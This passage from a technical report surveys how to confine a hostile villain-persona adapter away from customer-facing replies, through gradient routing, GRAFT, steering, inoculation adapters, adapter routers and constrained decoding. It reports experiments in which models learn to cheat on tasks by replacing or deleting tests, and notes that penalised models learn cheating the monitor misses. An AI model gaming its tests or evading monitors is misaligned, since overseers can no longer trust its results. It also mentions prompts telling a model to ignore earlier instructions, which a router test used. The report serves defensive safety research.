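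If the studio filters out rude replies before training, the filter will miss some and discard the useful content in those it catches. Instead, it can train on all the data and collect the rudeness in a part of the model that the studio can remove afterwards.

### Gradient routing

For each training example, the training software computes a gradient, which determines how far and in which direction to move every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In the simplest form, the change to weight *i* is

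−η × *mᵢ* × *gᵢ*,

where *gᵢ* is the gradient, η is the learning rate and *mᵢ* is the mask. If the mask is 1, the weight learns from the example as usual. If it is 0, the weight learns nothing from it.

Cloud and colleagues added spare neurons to a small model, trained it on children's stories, and routed what it learned from stories about trees and forests into those neurons, which they then deleted. When they had labelled every tree story, filtering those stories out of the training data made the knowledge hardest to restore. Routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did when they had labelled only some of the tree stories.

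They call the likely reason absorption. Training on labelled stories builds features for trees in the spare neurons. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled tree stories, where they already reduce the prediction error, so the rest of the network has less to learn. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the model's activations, and afterwards "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" were also among the words most closely aligned with it.

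Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method by dividing the data into three groups. Examples known to contain the unwanted material update only the removable weights. The model trains on examples known to be clean with the removable weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. The remaining examples train the whole network normally.

To measure how much leaked outside the removable part, they trained a bilingual model and removed its Spanish. In one run, 144 million words and word parts of Spanish were left unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish words and word parts, or 0.7% as many. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in this test had only 64 million weights. When they trained on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject, the method slowed learning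 of everything else by about 5 to 6%.

A developer can keep the removable part and switch it on only for some users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion weights with a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, so that an operator can turn a module on for trusted users and off for everyone else. In a smaller test on story topics, a model with one module on performed about as well on that module's topic as an ordinary model did after 99% of its training. On a topic whose module was off, it performed about as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training.

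A studio could treat its villain's hostility as such a module. But all three groups worked mainly with knowledge, and their language models learned it while being trained from scratch, which few studios could afford.

### GRAFT step by step

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to models that have already finished their main training, using a method called GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). The unwanted trait in the experiments was cheating on tasks, not hostility.

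Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. A model can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward too. A monitor flags some of the cheating but has blind spots. GRAFT then works in five steps:

1. Freeze the model and add two adapters of equal size, one to keep and one to remove.
2. Have the model attempt the tasks with both adapters on, and let the monitor flag the cheating it can detect.
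3. Update both adapters on the unflagged attempts, but only the removable adapter on the flagged ones.
4. Alongside this, train the kept adapter alone on anchor tasks, ideally ones where cheating is impossible.
5. Delete the removable adapter.

| Kind of attempt | Adapters switched on | Update to the kept adapter | Update to the removable adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | both | normal | normal |
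| Flagged | both | none | doubled |
| Anchor | kept adapter only | normal | none |

The doubling makes up for the missing update to the kept adapter. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than unflagged behaviour, so the monitor would in effect change the reward. Ward and colleagues want to avoid this because a model penalised for detected cheating can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

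The procedure includes anchor tasks because nothing else in it trains the model in the form people will use. Ward and colleagues also tried GRAFT on a very small model in six toy tasks. When they left out the anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of them.

Their adapters are not LoRA adapters but sets of extra neurons in every layer. When they tried LoRA, it separated the behaviours less well. They suspect this is because two LoRA corrections to the same matrix simply add up. If the corrections Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices at all, the error *L* would depend only on their sum, so that

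∂*L*/∂Δ₁ = ∂*L*/∂Δ₂,

and every unflagged example would teach both adapters the same thing. Real LoRA corrections are more restricted, but some of this effect probably remains. Separate neurons have their own non-linear step, so their gradients can differ. A studio whose tools support only LoRA should expect a less clean split.

### Cheating in two Qwen models

The main reinforcement learning experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a number puzzle. The model had to combine given integers to reach a target number and return both its solution and the code that tests it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that each number appears once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the replaced tests.

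| Version of the model | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for detected cheating | about 26%, by deleting the check |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38%, by replacing the test |
| GRAFT, removable adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The penalty stopped the model from replacing tests, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model honest. After GRAFT, the model cheated less than before the training. It also solved roughly 16 percentage points more of the puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible. The GRAFT figures are averages over eight training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

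The result is less informative about blind spots than it looks, because the removable adapter never had to absorb much undetected cheating. With GRAFT, the model learned to replace the tests. Doing so already earned the full reward, so the model had little reason to discover the other tricks. In a fixed set of training data, by contrast, the unlabelled hostile replies are there from the start, whatever the model does.

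The experiment with Qwen3-32B comes closer to that situation. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a fixed set of recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. They labelled a random fifth of the cheating attempts, so about 44% of the unlabelled data involved cheating. Even the anchor examples, a random 1% of the unlabelled data, included some cheating attempts.

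They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with a prompt that told it to cheat. After GRAFT, it never cheated. A model trained on perfectly filtered data and the model without any of this training each cheated on about 30% of the tasks. A model with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT also matched perfect filtering in the share of tasks solved correctly.

Zero in 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run. Without the prompt, the contrast mostly disappeared, and nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. That includes the two adapters without routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT did.

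GRAFT beat perfect filtering, which is surprising because filtering leaves no cheating to learn. The removable adapter may have pushed the model towards cheating during training, so that the kept adapter had to push the other way to fit the honest examples and still did so after the removable one was deleted. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring a user's instruction to cheat is not always desirable. Similarly, a help-desk model trained this way might become unable to write an angry line when somebody has a good reason to ask for one.

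### Supplying the trait from outside

In GRAFT, the removable adapter learns the trait during the same training run. Other methods add a ready-made version of the trait during training and remove it afterwards. Like inoculation prompting, they rely on the idea that training changes the remaining weights less if something else already makes the angry words likely.

In preventative steering, the developer adds a vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning to steer it towards the trait, and stops when the model goes into use. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used this method while teaching Qwen2.5-7B a thousand new facts, which normally also makes a model more willing to invent things. Accuracy on the new facts was 93% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 79% with enough preventative steering to keep invention at its original level. Steering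 the finished model away from invention instead reduced accuracy to 37%.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found weaker suppression. They fine-tuned three models on data full of either flattery or invention, which raised the trait scores to between 89% and 100%. With the strongest steering they tried, flattery still scored 28%, 60% and 76% in the three models, and invention between 70% and 95%. The gap could be because they steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, or because the trait was much more overt in their data.

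The vectors also changed behaviour they weren't meant to change. With the invention vector, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B complied with on a standard test fell from 72% to 4%. With the flattery vector, the share for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8% to 12%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a studio that steers with an anger vector should also check for changes in other behaviour.

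An inoculation adapter does the same job with weights. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze it and leave it on while they train a second adapter on the mixed data, then discard the first and keep the second. The studio could use its existing villain's adapter in this way, switching it on while training the help-desk adapter on the staff's replies. The two sets of data need not match, since adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as those trained on the same questions as the task.

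One of their nine experiments tests a hostile trait. The training data taught Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals, the wanted trait, and to produce hate speech, the unwanted one. Inoculation prompting failed because the model refused to write hate speech when prompted, so the prompt could not take the place of the training. The inoculation adapter suppressed the hate speech. Preventative steering apparently did too, since it worked in two of the three experiments on hard-to-elicit traits and failed only on flattery, where only the adapters had any effect.

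Prompts may work better on ordinary rudeness, which models produce more readily. In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Four of their five prompts lowered its harassment score, and the replies became slightly more persuasive. Part of that gain may come from the judge model, which perhaps rates polite replies as more persuasive.

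Across the nine experiments, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than prompting or steering did. Riché and colleagues tried to keep more of the wanted traits by adding gates that learn to turn the frozen adapter down, word by word. The gated versions did keep more of them, but they also let through more of the unwanted traits. The averages have wide uncertainty, so the methods could rank differently on other traits.

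The plain adapter has a clearer advantage on prompts that resemble the training prompt, which can bring the trait back in models trained with inoculation prompting. In three experiments where this happened, the trait did not return with the plain adapter. It returned somewhat with the gated version that kept the most of the wanted trait, but more weakly than with inoculation prompting.

| Method | What supplies the trait during training | What the developer has to provide |
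|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | a written request | a prompt that brings the trait out |
| Preventative steering | a fixed vector | contrasting replies from which to compute it |
| Inoculation adapter | a frozen adapter | separate data showing only the trait |
| GRAFT | an adapter that learns at the same time | labels for some of the mixed data |

Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with the other methods. In the number puzzle, prompting and steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the models solved fewer puzzles. But inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. In the programming experiment, GRAFT also did better than an inoculation adapter trained on the labelled cheating, again with one run of each.

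### Skills that disappear and traits that stay

Deleting part of a network can remove more than the trait. In GRAFT, unflagged examples update both adapters, so some of the wanted skill ends up in the adapter the developer deletes. Ward and colleagues' method often performed worse on the intended task than a simple penalty for detected cheating. The damage was greater when Cloud and colleagues removed virology from a larger model. At first the deletion worsened its predictions of general web text even more than its predictions of virology text, and they had to repair the model with a little further training.

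GRAFT can also fail because the model never practises the wanted skill. In one version of a toy sorting task, the model cheated on every attempt, including those where cheating earned nothing. GRAFT could not help because training had no honest attempts to reinforce.

In the opposite failure, the trait stays because what the removable adapter learns from labelled examples does not cover the unlabelled ones. In a toy arithmetic task, the model could earn extra reward by adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" to its answers. GRAFT worked when the monitor flagged answers with "indeed" and missed those with only the other words. When Ward and colleagues swapped the two groups, the finished model still added such words in about 60% of answers.

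This may be because about four fifths of the answers with any of these words contained "indeed" before training, so after the swap the monitor missed the most common form. Having fewer labels overall seems to do less damage. In several toy tasks, GRAFT still cut cheating a good deal when the monitor flagged only a random tenth of the cases it could detect.

Absorption would explain why a random tenth can be enough, but the evidence for it in GRAFT is weak. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the removable weights even with no mask. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their toy tasks but did not find a strong one.

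### What would differ for hostility

There seem to be no published tests of gradient routing on anger or hostility. The closest is another of the toy tasks, in which the model earned extra reward for using six gushing words, such as "lovely" and "thrilled". The monitor caught only answers containing "beautiful", but GRAFT still removed nearly all the gushing. This task involves emotional tone, but using six words is a far simpler behavior than showing contempt for a customer.

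A more basic difference is that a cheating attempt contains little worth learning, whereas a rude reply may contain the best explanation in the archive. GRAFT sends everything in a flagged reply to the removable adapter, so removing the adapter discards the explanation along with the insult, just as filtering out the reply would. Inoculation adapters and preventative steering may suit hostility better, because the part of the model that is kept learns from every reply.

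Routing could also work on units smaller than whole replies. Cloud and colleagues routed individual words, so the studio could mask the gradients for an insult without masking those for the refund instructions. This would work best for open abuse, because coldness has no particular words to mask and often comes from what the writer left out.

The labels would also miss some rudeness, because a classifier catches swearing more easily than sarcasm. If most of the rudeness in the archive is sarcastic, the labels would miss much of it, as the monitor missed "indeed". But if all kinds of anger share one direction inside the model, training on labelled insults might build features that absorb the sarcasm too. The studio could test this by labelling only the swearing, training with GRAFT, and having people rate the sarcasm that remains.

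Whatever the method, taking out the removable part does not restore the base model. The studio would be running the base model plus an adapter trained on unlabelled hostile replies, so it would have to measure the leak rate. It would not need that measurement if it could switch off its only adapter. If it wanted to keep the removable adapter for its villain, it would also have to measure retention. In the number puzzle, the model with both adapters on cheated by the detectable method in at most 38% of attempts, while after ordinary training it cheated that way in most attempts.

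## Choosing the adapter for each request

Switching off the villain's adapter protects only the requests that the studio's software sends to the base model, so this protection depends heavily on the router that sorts them.

Khan and Qin did not say what input their proposed format-aware router would use. It could draw on four kinds of information. The endpoint is the address to which a program sends its request, and a studio can give its game and its help desk different ones. The account identifies who is asking. The declared output format is a setting sent with the request, such as a requirement that the reply be JSON. The fourth is the text of the request, with or without the earlier conversation. The studio's code determines the endpoint, and a login determines the account. Users control the text and often the format, since anyone can ask for an answer laid out as a web page.

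Using this information, the router may turn one adapter on or off, choose among several, or set an adapter's strength. It can decide once per request, at each turn of a conversation, or for every token. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) chooses adapters separately for each layer of the model, but makes these choices once per request and keeps them for the whole reply.

### From routing errors to hostile replies

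Suppose a router can only turn the hostile adapter on or off. Let *f* be the share of ordinary requests that it wrongly sends to the adapter. Let *h*₁ be the hostile share of replies to ordinary requests with the adapter on, and *h*₀ the same share with it off. The leak rate is then

*L* = *f* × *h*₁ + (1 − *f*) × *h*₀.

The first term covers the misrouted requests and the second covers the rest.

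In an example with invented numbers, a router receives a million requests, 2% of them meant for the villain, and errs 1% of the time in each direction.

| Requests | Sent to the adapter | Sent to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 meant for the villain | 19,800 | 200 |
| 980,000 ordinary | 9,800 | 970,200 |

A router that is right 99% of the time still sends many ordinary requests to the adapter, because they outnumber the villain's by 49 to 1. Out of 1 million requests, the adapter handles 29,600, and about a third of those are ordinary requests sent there by mistake. If 90% of replies are hostile with the adapter on, 8,820 ordinary requests get a hostile reply.

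A villain's adapter might be milder about a refund than towards a hero, which would put *h*₁ below 90%. The studio shouldn't count on that, since the anger that Khan and Qin trained on maths questions was nearly as strong on general knowledge questions.

To cut the misrouted share of the adapter's traffic from a third to 1%, the router could let through only 200 of the ordinary requests in the million, or about one in 4,900. To verify that rate by the 3/*n* rule, the studio would need to test roughly 14,700 ordinary requests without a single error.

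Most routers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so the studio can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Most studios would probably accept a stricter threshold that cut *f* to 0.1% but kept 10% of the villain's requests from reaching the adapter. With that threshold, 882 ordinary requests would get hostile replies, and 2,000 players would get oddly polite replies from the villain.

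### Fixed rules and keys

The simplest router is a line of server code that turns the adapter on for requests from the game's villain endpoint and leaves it off for all others. If all requests arrive at one shared address, the server can check a key instead.

Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, used a key to protect personal data. They fine-tuned one adapter on documents such as court cases with the names left in, and another on the same documents with the names masked. Their router works in five steps:

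1. The organisation adds a key, a random string of 20 characters, to its private copy of the model's vocabulary as a single token.
2. An authorised user's prompt begins with this token.
3. The base model processes the prompt with no adapter on, and a small network examines the model's internal state at the first token.
4. If the network recognises the key, the server turns on the revealing adapter. If the key is wrong or missing, it turns on the masked one.
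5. The server removes the key and generates the reply.

A language model of this kind computes its state at each token only from that token and earlier ones. The router uses the state at the first token, so later text can't change the routing. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tried all 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary of a small Llama model as the first token, and only the key turned on the revealing adapter. In a separate test, the router handled all 3,922 prompts as intended. In 80 of them, the real key appeared in the wrong place, for example after an instruction to ignore what came before, and the router sent all 80 to the masked adapter.

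The argument and the exhaustive test together cover every possible prompt, which no sample of prompts could do. The result applies only to the trained router they tested, so Shaaban and Elmahallawy repeat the test before releasing a new router.

They did not study hostility, but the router does not use the adapters' contents, so the result should carry over to a villain. The studio would use the base model as the fallback. A garbled or missing key would then make the villain polite for one reply, which would lower retention slightly but would not leak any hostility.

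With perfect routing, *f* is zero and the leak rate equals *h*₀, so the fallback has to be good. In these experiments the fallback was the masked adapter, which wasn't perfect. With it, the small Llama model picked the correct name hidden in a court case from 50 candidates 11.8% of the time, compared with 29.4% with the revealing adapter and 2% by guessing.

A stolen key works until the organisation revokes it, and an authorised user can misuse a valid one. A studio whose own server assembles every prompt may not need a neural network to recognise the key, because ordinary code can compare two strings. Either method gives a stronger boundary than the password that Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained into a single set of weights, because a request without the key never runs through the hostile adapter. In their model, the weights that produced the trait also handled prompts without the password.

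### A learned on-off gate

The router uses a key to identify where a request comes from. To choose an adapter based on what the user is asking, the studio needs a router that classifies requests.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, built such a gate, called PRISM, for a different reason. They found that telling a model to act as an expert often improved its writing and its refusals of harmful requests, but made it worse at recalling facts. So they trained an adapter to answer as the model did when acting as an expert, and a gate to turn the adapter on only where it helps.

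The model makes its own training data. It writes questions for 12 personas, answers each question with and without the persona, and compares the two answers twice, once in each order. If it picks the persona's answer both times, the question becomes an example for turning the adapter on, and otherwise for leaving it off. For Qwen2.5-7B, this gave 282 "on" examples and 318 "off" examples.

The gate is a small network that decides once per question. Its input is the model's internal state at the last token of the question, taken after the first layer. The adapter changes only the later layers, so it can't affect the gate's input.

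The gate's final accuracy was 68.8%, and Hu and colleagues don't say whether they measured it on new questions. Always choosing "off" would have been right 53% of the time. The complete system nevertheless did well:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Open questions (score out of 10) | Factual questions answered correctly | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 7.56 | 71.7% | 60.3% |
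| Adapter without a gate | 7.53 | 67.4% | 59.6% |
| Adapter with the gate | 7.76 | 71.7% | 63.7% |

The gate turned the adapter on for about 6% of the factual questions, 73 to 78% of the harmful requests, and 10 to 100% of the open questions, depending on their category. This mediocre classifier could still preserve factual accuracy, probably because multiple-choice exam questions are easy to recognise and mistakes on them reduce accuracy only slightly, since an expert persona answers factual questions slightly worse than the plain model does.

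Misrouting requests to a villain's adapter would do more harm. If the router sent it 6% of ordinary requests and 90% of those replies were hostile, misrouting alone would produce a leak rate of 5.4%, or almost 53,000 hostile replies in the example above.

Hu and colleagues trained the gate to predict whether the adapter would improve an answer. A studio would also have to change the labels, marking its examples by context instead, which may be easier to learn. The study didn't measure how often a persona's tone appeared where it was unwanted, so its results are better evidence about how gates work than about how well they confine a trait.

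On two models trained for step-by-step reasoning, the gate left the adapter off for 97.6% and 99.4% of queries. With a hostile adapter, readers could mistake such rates for excellent containment when the adapter is hardly being used.

### A gate with intermediate settings

The gate in *CLEAR* (2026) gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and every adapted layer multiplies the adapter's correction by that score. The adapter makes the model refuse harmful requests, so the mistake equivalent to a hostile reply to a customer is refusing a harmless request.

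The base model first processes the prompt with the adapter off. A small network then turns the states from three of the base model's layers into the score, which applies to the whole reply. The training set had about 262,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful. The adapter trained only on the harmful prompts, while the gate trained on all of them. The gate's training added a penalty whenever a harmful prompt did not score clearly higher than a harmless one.

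| Model | Adapter | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | School maths answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 32.25% | 2.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | gated | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | none | 9.5% | 4.8% | 46.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | always on | 1.0% | 4.4% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | gated | 0.0% | 9.6% | 41.6% |

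With Llama, the gated adapter stopped nearly all attacks, avoided about four fifths of the damage to maths performance, and caused fewer needless refusals than the always-on adapter. With Gemma, though, the gated adapter caused more than twice as many refusals of harmless prompts as the always-on one.

A likely reason is that the two adapters were trained on different examples. The ungated adapter's training data included harmless prompts with normal answers. The gated adapter was trained only to refuse harmful prompts, so it also refused harmless ones when the gate turned it up by mistake. In the formula, the gated adapter's *h*₁ was probably higher. A studio could lower *h*₁ by including some calm answers to ordinary questions in the villain's training data, so that a routing error does less harm.

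A gate can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones reliably even when their average scores are close. In four Qwen2.5 models, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, rose from 0.78 for the smallest model to 0.96 for the largest. But the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts differed by only 0.09 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest. If villain scenes averaged 0.70 under a gate with that larger gap, ordinary help-desk requests would average 0.46, and the villain's adapter would run at nearly half strength on them.

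A score of this type never quite reaches zero, so no request gets the unmodified base model unless the studio rounds scores below some cut-off down to zero. Without a cut-off, the studio has to measure the share of hostile replies at several adapter strengths. The leak rate is the average of that share over ordinary requests, using the strength each request receives.

*CLEAR* lists two kinds of gating error among its limitations: turning the safety adapter on when it isn't needed and leaving it off when it is. Leaving it off is the more harmful error for a safety adapter. A studio that copied the design for a hostile adapter would have to set the gate to favor leaving the adapter off, because turning it on by mistake would do more harm.

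Existing classifiers may work poorly in place of a gate built for the task. When the researchers used PromptGuard to route a set of harmful and harmless prompts, it flagged nearly all of them, because it is designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model rather than to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A studio that used a toxicity classifier to recognise villain scenes could make a worse mistake by routing its angriest customers' messages to the villain adapter.

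### Blending adapters at every token

*LARA* (Ekin, Choi and Jie, 2026) keeps seven behaviours loaded at once on a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Six are skills, such as maths, medicine and summarising. The seventh, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, is the closest to a trait. Each behaviour has its own small modules, which add a correction to the model's activations between layers. For every token, a router gives the seven behaviours weights that add up to one, and the model adds their corrections in those proportions.

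On maths text the maths behaviour received 96% of the weight on average, and on medical text the medical behaviour received 94%. Two similar coding behaviours were harder to separate, and one of them received only 56% on its own material. The preference behaviour received 13% on general instructions, where another behaviour received the most weight, and 3% on maths and medicine.

These figures describe the router, but Ekin and colleagues did not test whether the preference behaviour changed the generated text where it had some weight, so nobody knows whether a 3% weight is noticeable. They measured the effect of the skills by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a given text better and is a poor measure of tone.

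The design is awkward for confinement because the weights always add up to one across the seven behaviours, with none reserved for the plain base model. If one of the seven were a villain persona, it would contribute a little to every word the help desk wrote.

An adapter can have a large effect even at a small weight. Ekin and colleagues also ran a coding module at different strengths. The perplexity was 5.34 with the module off, 2.01 at half strength and 1.71 at full strength, so half strength produced about 92% of the improvement. If hostility behaved the same way, a villain adapter at half strength would be almost as hostile as at full strength. It might also behave less regularly, as Boggia's verbal tic did. When the router is unsure, leaving the adapter off is therefore safer than partly activating it.

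Deciding at every token also gives a router more chances to be wrong. Suppose it turns the hostile adapter fully on for 0.1% of the tokens in ordinary replies, and these errors occur independently of one another. In a reply of 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Real errors would come in clusters, so they would affect a smaller share of replies. A single token is rarely an insult, but a sharp word early in a reply makes another more likely.

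Per-token routing lets one reply contain both voices, so a narrator could stay neutral while the villain speaks between quotation marks. To keep every trace of the villain out of the narration, the studio would need a router that sets the villain adapter's weight to exactly zero outside the quotation marks.

### Why format is a weak guide

Format-aware routing assumes that the form of a request reveals its context. In the studio's case it mostly doesn't:

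| Request | Format | Should the villain answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A player challenges the villain | chat | yes |
| A customer asks about a refund | chat | no |
| The game engine requests the villain's next line | JSON | yes |
| The studio's app requests an order's status | JSON | no |

Even a strong correlation might not be enough. Suppose 90% of villain requests ask for JSON and only 10% of ordinary ones do. The million requests above would then include 18,000 villain requests for JSON and 98,000 ordinary ones. A router that turned the adapter on for JSON would send it mostly ordinary requests, and about 9% of all ordinary requests would get a hostile reply.

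The format is also hard to infer when nobody declares it. In *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026), the base model chose among 30 specialist adapters using a short description of each. It chose suitably for 59 of 60 test queries, while keyword matching did so for only 32%. With so few queries, the true error rate could be between about 0.3% and 9%, and 9% would be far too high for an adapter trained to write a villain.

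On larger sets of queries, the choice depended heavily on vocabulary. Requests containing telltale words such as "redact" or "sequence diagram" reached the right specialist 93 to 97% of the time. Requests for a structured command to another program that didn't mention a call, JSON or an API usually stayed with the base model, though some went to a specialist in database queries, whose output has a similar shape. A villain scene and a complaint about the villain also share most of their vocabulary.

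The router can choose an adapter by the request's format if only one product can send that format. For example, if only the game engine can request villain lines in a particular format, that format identifies the game engine as a key would. This stops working once a user can ask for the same format in a chat message. A request sent to the villain adapter by mistake can still get an angry reply, because anger trained in one format appears in others.

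### Requests that belong to both contexts

Suppose a customer asks a help desk where a parcel is and also requests a short story about a rude pirate for the children. If the router picks one adapter for the whole request, either the pirate will be polite or the villain adapter will answer the delivery question. The first mistake is clearly less harmful.

The reverse also happens, as when a player in the middle of a villain scene asks how to cancel a subscription. A router that runs at every turn could send this question to the base model if it takes the latest message into account. But if it uses only the latest message, it will misroute replies like "go on", which make no sense without the preceding scene. If it uses the whole conversation, 20 turns of threats may outweigh one sentence about a subscription. *CLEAR* covers only single-turn text, and *Adaptive Minds* was tested on single questions,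 so neither offers much guidance here.

During a role-play, the game engine might request a JSON object with the villain's line in one field and the price of an item in another. Only the villain's line should be hostile, so no single adapter suits the whole reply. The studio could request the two fields separately and combine them with ordinary code.

Shekar and Krishnan describe a more flexible way to split a request. The base model uses each adapter as a tool, sending it a smaller question and then writing the final reply itself once it has the answer. For the customer with the parcel, the base model would get a pirate story from the villain's adapter and write the delivery information in its own voice. To keep the villain's text out of the base model's context, the studio could insert the story after the base model finishes the rest of the reply.

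Splitting a request among several adapters doesn't always help. On 100 knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62% when it chose a single adapter, 58% when it could consult several in turn, and 56% without adapters. These differences are weak evidence because there were only about 20 questions per subject. Questions about a single subject also have little need to be split.

### Routing by content or by product

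Most research on routing by content concerns skills, where a wrong choice often does little harm. D Souza and colleagues tested 48 adapters, each trained for one task. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score was 58.2 when every question went to the adapter for its own task, and 50.2 when their method chose. When they removed the right adapter from the pool, the score fell only to 47.7, because adapters for similar tasks could partly replace it. The villain's adapter is no such substitute on a refund question. Their method also always picks the highest-ranked adapters, even if none suits the request, so a studio would have to add the option of choosing none.

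Routing by product or account avoids these errors of judgement. Its mistakes come from faulty configuration and stolen credentials, which engineers already know how to look for. Neither retraining the model nor anything a customer types changes which adapter is chosen. But because this kind of routing doesn't examine content, it also can't detect an attempt at manipulation or a sincere question about a refund. Shaaban and Elmahallawy's router, for example, ignores everything after the key.

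How much this matters depends on how many ordinary questions people ask inside the game. Suppose 10,000 of the 980,000 ordinary requests come from players in a villain scene, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Router | Ordinary requests reaching the adapter | Hostile replies to them | Villain requests that miss the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 9,800 | 8,820 | 200 |
| Product only | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
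| Product first, then content | 100 | 90 | 200 |

With these numbers, the two methods do about equally badly alone, and combining them works roughly a hundred times better. In the combination, the product rule decides whether the adapter is available, and the content gate can only turn it off. An error by the content gate at the help desk then has no effect, because the product rule has already excluded the adapter.

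The 1% error rate is probably too optimistic for questions in the middle of a villain scene, which are the hardest to classify. At a 10% error rate, the combined router would let 1,000 of these questions through and cause 900 hostile replies, still about a tenth as many as either method alone.

The difference is larger when people provoke the system on purpose. A customer who discovers that villain-like language turns on the adapter can make a content router fail almost every time. If the product rule were applied first, the same customer would have to enter the game before the adapter could turn on. An account setting could narrow access further, for example to adults who have chosen the harsh version. Any remaining hostile replies would go to people who had just asked to talk to a villain.

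## Restricting the output with constrained decoding

If the router mistakenly sends a customer's request to the hostile adapter, constrained decoding can still limit what the customer reads, because it restricts the words the model can choose without changing its weights. The studio's server would attach a grammar or schema to every help-desk request but not to villain scenes, so the villain's dialogue would be unaffected.

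Constrained decoding makes it impossible for the model to produce text outside the grammar. Asking for a format in the prompt is much weaker, because the model can ignore the request. The request can even act as a cue for misaligned answers, as JSON templates did for Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model.

### Masking and rescaling

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that constrained decoding adds to ordinary generation. In slightly more detail, it runs as follows:

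1. A checker takes the text so far and works out which tokens could come next without breaking the grammar.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. This step is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again, until it picks the token that ends the reply.

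If *P*(*s*) is the model's probability for token *s*, and *Z* is the total probability of all the permitted tokens, a permitted token ends up with

*P*′(*s*) = *P*(*s*) / *Z*.

Suppose the help desk uses the model to sort complaints, and the schema permits only the labels "refund", "reject" and "escalate". The hostile adapter is on by mistake. With invented numbers, the mask has this effect:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
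|---|---|---|
| Insults | 92% | 0% |
| "refund" | 2% | 25% |
| "reject" | 5% | 62.5% |
| "escalate" | 1% | 12.5% |

Here *Z* is 0.08, so masking makes every permitted label 12.5 times as likely. This removes the insult but keeps the hostile model's ranking of the permitted labels, so "reject" is still two and a half times as likely as "refund". A polite model might have ranked "refund" first, but masking can't restore that order.

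Labels longer than one token can distort the ranking. Suppose the only permitted replies are "You qualify" and "No refund". The hostile model begins with "You" 90% of the time, nearly always to start an insult, and with "No" 10% of the time. After "You" it gives "qualify" a probability of 1%, and after "No" it gives "refund" 50%. Without a mask, it would write "No refund" in 5% of replies and "You qualify" in 0.9%. With the mask, both first words keep their probabilities but each has only one permitted continuation, so 90% of customers get a refund. The distortion favours the customer here, but with other wording it could work against them. Single-token labels, such as A, B and C, avoid the problem.

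Constrained decoding guarantees that every finished reply belongs to the set the grammar describes, which is how *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines a hard constraint. Unlike training with a cue, it guarantees this for every prompt, including one from a customer trying to provoke the model.

The guarantee depends on the software, though. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data, and tested six constrained decoding systems on them. The best supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial systems from OpenAI and Google usually covered the fewest, but they rarely produced an invalid reply to a schema they had accepted. For containment, rejecting a schema is better than accepting it and failing to enforce it, because a rejection stops the studio before launch, while an unenforced rule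 lets hostile text through.

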